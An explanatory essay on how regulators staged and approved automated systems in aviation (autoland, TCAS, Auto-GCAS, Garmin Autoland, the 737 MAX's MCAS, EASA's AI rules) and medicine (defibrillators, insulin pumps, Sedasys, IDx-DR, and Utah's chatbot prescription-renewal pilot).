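In thick fog, pilots are less able to intervene. They may see the runway only seconds before touchdown, if at all. They can abandon the landing and climb away, but they can't finish it by hand, so the automatic system has to keep working after one of its parts fails. The Trident had three control channels and disconnected any channel whose output differed from the other two. British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, roughly a tenth of the rate for landings by pilots at the time.

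The airline built up a record of automatic landings in clear weather, and the regulators lowered the visibility limit in stages until the Trident could land in fog in the early 1970s. The clear-weather landings tested the same equipment later used in fog, but with a pilot who could see and correct a mistake, so passengers took on little extra risk while the evidence accumulated.

Airliners now routinely land automatically. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the standards for landing in very low visibility, known as Category III, require double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. The airport must also have suitable guidance equipment. Regulators therefore approve automatic landing only at particular airports, and even a certified aircraft can't use it in fog at an airport without that equipment.

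### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and predicts their paths. When a collision is about 25 seconds away, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate to give opposite instructions. The pilots still fly the aircraft, which works because they need only a few of those 25 seconds to react.

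TCAS also entered service in steps. Engineers first put prototypes on two Boeing 727s of the American airline Piedmont, with displays that only trained observers could see. They learned how often the alerts came and in what circumstances, without letting the system influence a flight. The FAA certified a later version in 1986, and a Piedmont crew then used it on passenger flights, but only in clear weather. In 1988 United and Northwest began using it full time, including in cloud. By then Congress had voted to require TCAS on larger airliners, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

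These trials couldn't settle what a crew should do if TCAS and an air traffic controller gave opposite instructions. In January 2001 a Japan Airlines captain obeyed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb. He narrowly missed another of the airline's jets, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb, while the TCAS in the other aircraft, a Boeing 757 cargo jet, issued an instruction to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died, most of them children. The controller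 didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew.

German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns that a crew is responding must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the danger is over.

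Pilots must follow TCAS over the controller because its instructions to the two aircraft work only as a pair. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, the result can be worse than if neither aircraft had it. Regulators had certified the equipment thoroughly, but they had not finished transferring authority from the controller to the machine, and testing the equipment alone would not have exposed that. The transfer is still imperfect in practice. In 2017 Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that pilots followed TCAS instructions inaccurately about a quarter of the time. Airbus now offers an option that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, though pilots can still take over.

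### The military system that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014, can take control when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn and can't respond to a warning. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, then returns control once the path is safe. The pilot can override it at any moment with a switch on the control stick.

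Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a machine that took the controls during a low attack run could cause a crash. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. To avoid nuisance activations, the system waits until about a second and a half before the last moment when a pull-up would work. Test pilots who deliberately flew at mountains found that they would nearly always have pulled up by then. The late trigger leaves little margin for map errors, but the designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it switched on.

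In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Because the survivors can be named and there is a flight recording for each, the harm caused by the system's slow arrival is unusually easy to see. Engineers had flown a working version in the late 1990s, and F-16 pilots went on dying in the kind of crash it prevents. Money and pilots' distrust seem to have caused more of that delay than certification did. After the success on the F-16, Lockheed Martin began fitting the system to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule.

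Auto-GCAS is easier to approve than a civilian system would be. The Air Force owns the aircraft and decides whether they are fit to fly, and the person most at risk from a wrong activation is the pilot the system protects. A version for airliners would also put passengers at risk, and airline pilots seldom fly towards the ground at high speed or black out in turns.

### Garmin Autoland

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The accident led the electronics company Garmin to develop Autoland for small aircraft. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, and it can start itself, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain. It announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes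 and shuts down the engines. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing about two years later. The FAA certified the system in 2020, after many test flights and an analysis of how it could fail.

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held Garmin's Autoland to a lower reliability standard than Category III systems. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the one-in-a-billion standard would have put Autoland out of reach of many small aircraft. He called the loss of the crew a "post-catastrophic" event, because the people on board would probably die without Autoland. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has specified which requirements the regulators relaxed, so outsiders can't judge how large the concession was.

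The reasoning is sound as long as the pilots really cannot fly. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashed once in every 1,000 landings. It would cut the chance of death from near certainty to 0.1 percent for passengers whose only pilot had collapsed, but it would be far more dangerous than an ordinary landing by two fit pilots in good weather. The approval therefore depended on the pilots' condition as well as on the machine.

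Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, although neither pilot was incapacitated. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. Autoland switched itself on, broadcast a message that the pilot was incapacitated, and flew the plane to an airport near Denver, where it landed safely. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports the operator's explanation that they left the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They could have switched it off, and the operator said they were ready to do so.

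The FAA-approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which a pilot is incapacitated. But US rules let the pilot in command break any rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires, so pilots can override that limit in the kind of situation Autoland was built for. Conscious pilots may well have been safer with Autoland than without it that day, but nobody had tested that comparison, and one safe landing is not enough evidence to decide it.

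Because Garmin had designed Autoland for passengers, it kept them away from the controls. The King Air's pilots found they could talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the landing. Autoland also can't break off an approach and try again, which the flight manual didn't mention. A pilot supervising the system would want to know both facts, and might otherwise trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. *The Air Current* judged that if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame. The FAA opened an investigation, and Garmin said it would learn from the case. More than 1,700 aircraft carry the system, so other crews will probably face the same choice.

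### How the 737 MAX won approval

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to push it higher still, and the control column felt lighter than the rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down, without alerting the pilots, by moving the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail).

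In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was also turning or pulling up hard enough to produce a strong g-force. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now cause it to force the nose down repeatedly.

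The ban on single failures did not prevent this because it applies only to failures that the maker has classed as catastrophic. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share the pilot's finding with the FAA. The software did what its requirements specified, so stricter checking of the code under DO-178C would not have prevented the crashes.

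For decades, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything and a company's own specialists usually know the design best. On the 737 MAX, it delegated the great majority of the certification plans to Boeing. The people best placed to question MCAS therefore worked for a company that was racing to compete with Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need that training. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

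Delegation was only part of the failure. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's submissions had never presented MCAS as one complete function. Even if FAA engineers had reviewed every page themselves, they might have missed the danger, because the information was scattered across documents and some of it was out of date. But an independent team would have had less reason to accept the four-second assumption and would have been freer to ask what would happen if the sensor failed.

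On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then reminded pilots how to cut power to the stabiliser. It estimated that without a repair the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, four and a half months after the first crash.

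The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. The FAA also requires simulator training.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew, and about significant changes to such a system. The FAA can still delegate approvals to manufacturers, but before it does so for a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and the law penalises managers who put pressure on them.

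At Congress's direction, the FAA also revised its certification guidance in 2024 to emphasise that makers should document failure modes and pilots' response times. Makers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists on whether crews will notice a fault and respond in time, and should test complex cases in a simulator or in flight. If crews can't be relied on, the maker has to change the task or the system. This directly addresses the error behind MCAS. But the FAA still allows a maker to count on pilots once it has justified doing so, so the severity class still depends on a judgement about how pilots will respond.

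### Machine learning

Engineers wrote the rules that govern all the machines described so far. Machine learning instead derives a program's behaviour from examples, which breaks the link that DO-178C requires between requirements and code. A network that recognises runways may contain millions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, also objects that AI systems can respond differently to identical inputs. This is true of many chatbots, but designers can avoid it by building a network with fixed weights that always gives the same output for the same input. Restoring the link to requirements is harder.

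Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance only up to level C, for tasks such as reading runway signs. They studied ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. In its raw form, ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory. They trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table, checked every entry, and made a separate list of the entries the networks got wrong. The system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

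The networks matched the table for at least 97% of entries, and with the list the answers matched every time. The method cut the size of the horizontal version almost a thousandfold. It is a promising way to use a neural network without having to trust it, but it works because engineers already had a table of answers to check against. A network that interprets camera images has no such table. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study, and the check covers only the situations in the table, not the values between them. The check also can't show that the table gives good advice, so it would miss a mistake like the one in MCAS's requirements.

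EASA is writing rules for such systems. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 covers systems that only process information, with no link to decisions, and the three levels above it concern decisions and actions:

- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person, for example by analysing information or suggesting a decision.
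- **Level 2:** the AI works alongside a person and can decide and act automatically under that person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI operates with little or no human intervention as events unfold.

Level 3 includes full automation. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and advises regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. That question would have been useful to ask about Boeing's four-second assumption.

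On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2. The proposal must fit aviation law to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026 EASA issued a draft of its third concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is far away or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The concept paper is guidance, and in September EASA still described it as a basis for future rules. European and American standards bodies are also preparing a technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, known in Europe as ED-324, which they aimed to finish in December 2026.

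EASA can consider AI systems for certification before its general rules are finished. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that the ordinary rules don't cover. This lets regulators learn from real projects before they set general rules. It also means that a regulator and one applicant settle some of the important questions about what a machine may do.

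The roadmap listed public confidence in AI as an open question, and EASA has since surveyed aviation professionals on the ethics of using it. Regulators have seldom asked the public directly. They publish draft rules for public comment, but few passengers would know that a draft exists or be able to follow it. Congress voted to require TCAS and, later, to tighten certification, both times after people had died. Automatic landing and Garmin's Autoland needed no such vote. Passengers arguably consent to the automation they know about by continuing to fly, and aviation's safety record gives them good reason to. They can't consent to a system they have never heard of, and before the Lion Air crash even the pilots of the 737 MAX hadn't heard of MCAS.

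## Medicine: how machines were allowed to treat patients

Patients normally consent to treatment, which gives medicine a form of permission that aviation lacks. But someone in cardiac arrest can't consent to a shock, and many patients don't know which parts of their care a machine controls. The FDA bases its requirements on a device's risk and novelty, and has no separate test for how much the device decides by itself.

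### The FDA's three routes

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without review. Most Class II devices need clearance under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. The technology can differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker has data showing its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applications include no clinical trial.

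A 510(k) application compares one product with another, so it needn't show that either helps patients. Small differences can also add up, because each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that Congress had never designed the process to establish safety and effectiveness. The committee recommended replacing it, but Congress kept it. Repeating full trials for thousands of devices that barely differ from proven ones would be very expensive and produce little new information.

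Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker must show that the FDA's general rules, plus "special controls" written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls can include clinical testing, user training and particular warnings. A device authorized this way can serve as the predicate for rivals' 510(k) submissions, so the FDA's first decision on a new kind of machine sets the terms for later ones.

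Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the strictest. The manufacturer usually has to run a clinical trial of the device itself, and the FDA normally inspects the factory.

### Defibrillators for bystanders

The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, tested whether ordinary people could use AEDs well enough to save lives. Researchers in 24 North American regions recruited 993 community units, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes. Volunteers in some units, chosen at random, learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Volunteers in the other units also learned to use an AED and had one at hand. In the CPR-only units, 15 of 107 people with a definite cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital, compared with 30 of 128 in the units with AEDs. No volunteer gave an inappropriate shock.

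The survival rates were 14% and 23%, but with only 45 survivors the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7% more survivors to almost four times as many. Only two of the survivors had collapsed in residential buildings, which suggested that the setting mattered as much as the AED. A larger trial in 2008 supported this. About half of its 7,001 participants, all of whom had survived a heart attack, were given home AEDs. Over roughly three years, 6.4% of those with a device died, compared with 6.5% of those without. Few of the cardiac arrests happened at home with someone there to see them. The FDA had cleared a home AED for sale without a prescription in 2004. Its judgment of the product was sound, even though home use turned out to save few lives.

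The accuracy standard for AEDs is deliberately stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that an AED should recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop, and withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. A missed case can be caught when the device analyses the rhythm again a minute or two later, whereas a shock to a healthy heart could itself cause an arrest.

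Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) reached the market through 510(k) clearance, although the FDA had always put them in its strictest class. The law let the agency delay requiring premarket approval for types of device that dated from before 1976. In January 2015, the FDA ordered every AED maker to apply for that approval. Between 2005 and 2014, it had received about 72,000 reports of AED failures, and makers had issued 111 recalls. The agency traced many of the problems to design and manufacturing, including parts bought from suppliers.

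Those reports don't show how often AEDs failed dying patients, since many came from routine checks and nobody counted how often the devices worked. They do show that the software, the part people worry about in automated decisions, judged heart rhythms well. The main danger was a battery or circuit that failed after years on a wall, and the stricter route lets the FDA examine the factory and each important design change.

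### Implanted defibrillators and the threshold for acting

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator sits under the skin with a wire running into the heart. It monitors every beat, and when the heart races dangerously, it delivers a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. Nobody confirms the treatment first, and the patient may already be unconscious. The FDA approved the first such device in 1985.

A doctor chooses the heart rate at which the device acts and how long it waits. For years doctors commonly programmed it to act within a few seconds because they assumed delay was dangerous. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that assumption in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients at high risk of a dangerous rhythm to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

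| Setting | When the device treated | Patients given unneeded treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

Many fast rhythms stop on their own, so a device that waits treats fewer people who don't need it. Most of the treatment avoided was pacing, but needless shocks also roughly halved. The high-rate setting cut the risk of death by about 55% compared with the conventional one. The reduction with the delayed setting was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only 71 people died in the trial. The researchers could not establish why fewer people had died, though unneeded treatment can damage or destabilise a weak heart.

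All three settings were available on approved devices, so approval had left open a choice that may have halved the death rate. A regulator who approves an adjustable machine needs to know which settings people will use. MADIT-RIT also suggests that a machine shouldn't always react as fast as it can, because in these patients the extra seconds helped the device tell a real emergency from a passing one. In 2015 an international group of heart-rhythm societies recommended higher thresholds and longer delays for most patients like these.

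### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to live, but too much can cause seizures, coma or death. In September 2016 the FDA gave premarket approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first pump to adjust its own background dose of insulin. A sensor under the skin measured glucose every five minutes, and software raised, lowered or stopped the flow. The user still had to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and confirm the dose for it.

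In the main trial, 124 people aged 14 and over used the system at home for three months. None had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, the dangerous condition that too little insulin causes. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 67% to 72%. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention that participants receive. In a later six-month randomised trial, 112 people used Tandem's Control-IQ and 56 used an ordinary insulin pump with a glucose sensor. The Control-IQ group's time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%.

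The FDA authorised the controller in Control-IQ through the De Novo route in 2019, which opened the easier 510(k) route to later systems. In 2023 it used that route to clear the iLet, whose user enters only a body weight to start and then describes each meal as usual, larger or smaller. Later controllers therefore made more of the dosing decisions but faced a less demanding review. The change is reasonable as long as the special controls hold, because a regulator can learn something about similar devices from evidence about early ones. But the iLet's own trial mattered too. Average blood sugar fell, but there were 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years, against 10.8 with standard care. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the 13-week trial was too short to settle it.

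Users can override automated insulin pumps during the day, but at night the pumps dose them unsupervised while they sleep. Insulin works over hours, so a pump can correct many of its mistakes by cutting the next dose, and alarms can wake the user before the danger becomes acute, whereas a single wrong shock or large injection leaves no time for either.

### Sedasys, which hospitals didn't want

Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson company, used the drug propofol to sedate patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored oxygen, breathing and blood pressure, and checked alertness by asking the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient stopped responding or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the drug.

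The main trial of Sedasys randomly assigned 1,000 adults to either the machine or the usual sedatives, given by the examining doctor's own team. Researchers scored how far and for how long each patient's oxygen fell. The average score was 24 with Sedasys and 88 with usual care, and Sedasys patients also recovered faster. The trial didn't compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the expensive service that the company hoped to replace.

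An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's automated sedation machine, but the agency refused the next year. After an appeal, the FDA approved it in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Anaesthetists had lobbied against the machine. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that it cost about $150 a procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost $2,000. Few hospitals bought it, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016.

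Professional self-interest may have played a part in Sedasys's commercial failure, but the approval conditions also weakened the product. Hospitals saved less money because they had to keep an anaesthetist within reach, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than the machine was allowed to give. FDA approval alone gave hospitals no reason to want it. A regulator that requires human backup should expect it to reduce the benefit of automation as well as the risk.

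### IDx-DR and the first autonomous diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. The IDx-DR software lets general clinics screen for this damage. An assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor reading the photographs. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, as the first autonomous AI system to give a diagnosis.

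The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they locked the software and set minimum scores with the FDA. They compared its results with an independent reading centre's grades of more detailed images from the same patients. The software caught 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity), against a minimum of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest (its specificity), against a minimum of 82.5%. These figures are adjusted because the trial recruited extra patients likely to have the disease. The FDA used the unadjusted figures, 87.4% and 89.5%.

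Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had the disease. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25. It also flagged 65 people who didn't have the disease, so about a quarter of its referrals were unnecessary. That share would be higher in an ordinary clinic, where fewer patients have the disease. If 100 of 1,000 patients had it, the software would flag about 87 people correctly and 84 wrongly. Missing one case in eight is tolerable mainly because retinal disease usually progresses slowly and patients are tested again a year later, and because many of these patients would otherwise not have been tested at all. A device that decides whether to restart a heart would need a different justification for the same error rate.

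IDx also agreed to accept malpractice liability for the software's diagnoses, though the FDA hadn't required it to. The company did so because a doctor who doesn't read the images can hardly be held responsible for the diagnosis.

### Software that only advises

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally fell outside the exemption. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026, saying it wouldn't enforce its device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

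The new policy makes sense if doctors check the software's recommendation. When one treatment is clearly right, listing worse alternatives doesn't help. But a single recommendation is also easier to accept without checking, and the exemption relies on that check. The FDA still expects to review software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to examine its reasoning.

### Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions

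In the same month, Utah went much further than advice. Its legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed by all parties in October 2025 despite its title, allows a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The drugs include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and blood clots. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

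To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. Its chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the case fits its guidelines, the chatbot sends the renewal to a pharmacy and labels it as the work of an AI. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

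The agreement reduces human checking in three steps. Doctors licensed in Utah review all renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and all renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. This staged approval resembles the way airlines practised automatic landings in clear weather before regulators allowed them in fog. Unlike the rules for those landings, the agreement sets no standard for moving to the next step. Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. The samples are also small for detecting rare dangers. Even if there were no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 80.

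Utah's agreement states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the technology. The state promised not to punish what would otherwise be unlicensed practice. It also promised not to punish any doctor who is the named prescriber for a renewal but never dealt with the patient, so a renewal can carry a doctor's name even when no human made the decision. Utah could waive only state law. Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

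The reason for removing the doctor here is a shortage of doctors. Speed can't justify it, because a renewal can nearly always wait a few hours. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. The second figure is a poor guide to how many lives a chatbot could save. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that only about 30% of the problem comes from people having trouble getting the prescription, and some of that is cost. Nobody yet knows how many people would have gone without their medicines if the chatbot hadn't been available.

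### The first five months

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommendations. Press reports gave either 91% or 97% as the rate of agreement between doctors and the AI.

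The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. For 100 typical requests, these percentages give the following.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
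| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought that right | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is the better guide. Second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so their review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 66 cases where the first doctor agreed, they might have found errors there. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, although doctors who agree can both be wrong.

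Both figures also make the system look better than it may be, because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot had failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the doctor might never have learned of it. The sample was small, and the figures measure how often the doctors and the AI agreed, not whether patients stayed well. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

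An earlier update by the state, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. There was also no solid evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

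Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's office said it wasn't in a hurry for that. Such tuning should be taken seriously because, as MADIT-RIT suggests, changing a threshold can matter as much as changing a device. Approving more renewals could mean that fewer patients are sent away without a medicine they need, but also that the chatbot renews more prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped.

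### The licensing board objects

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal is a medical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

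The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to examine the data, but reminded members that their role was advisory and that they were legally expected to act in public meetings.

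The state had the better argument about immediate danger, because in April a doctor was checking every renewal. But that argument no longer applies once phase two begins, and the board was objecting to where the pilot was heading. The American College of Physicians raised the same objection in June, when it opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time of renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had already backed the board's call for suspension.

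The state's comparison with ordinary practice is more useful than either letter. In its May memorandum, the state notes that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. An AI that asks about side effects every time could be more thorough than a tired doctor. But the state also concedes that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, but not require either, because a requirement would shut out many of the people with no regular doctor.

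Outside criticism changed the pilot. The memorandum proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and the slides for the board record that one drug was removed. For anti-clotting drugs such as apixaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It also proposed requiring a recent blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. That is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's statement that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. A body of practising doctors might have caught these problems before launch. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor, though the state also has a wider advisory group with many clinicians.

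Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. IDx had accepted liability for its diagnoses eight years earlier, but patients in Utah used Doctronic for months before the state dealt with the question. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had called the contract unclear about who is accountable when an AI error injures someone. Her article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but she warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without facing the original scrutiny again.

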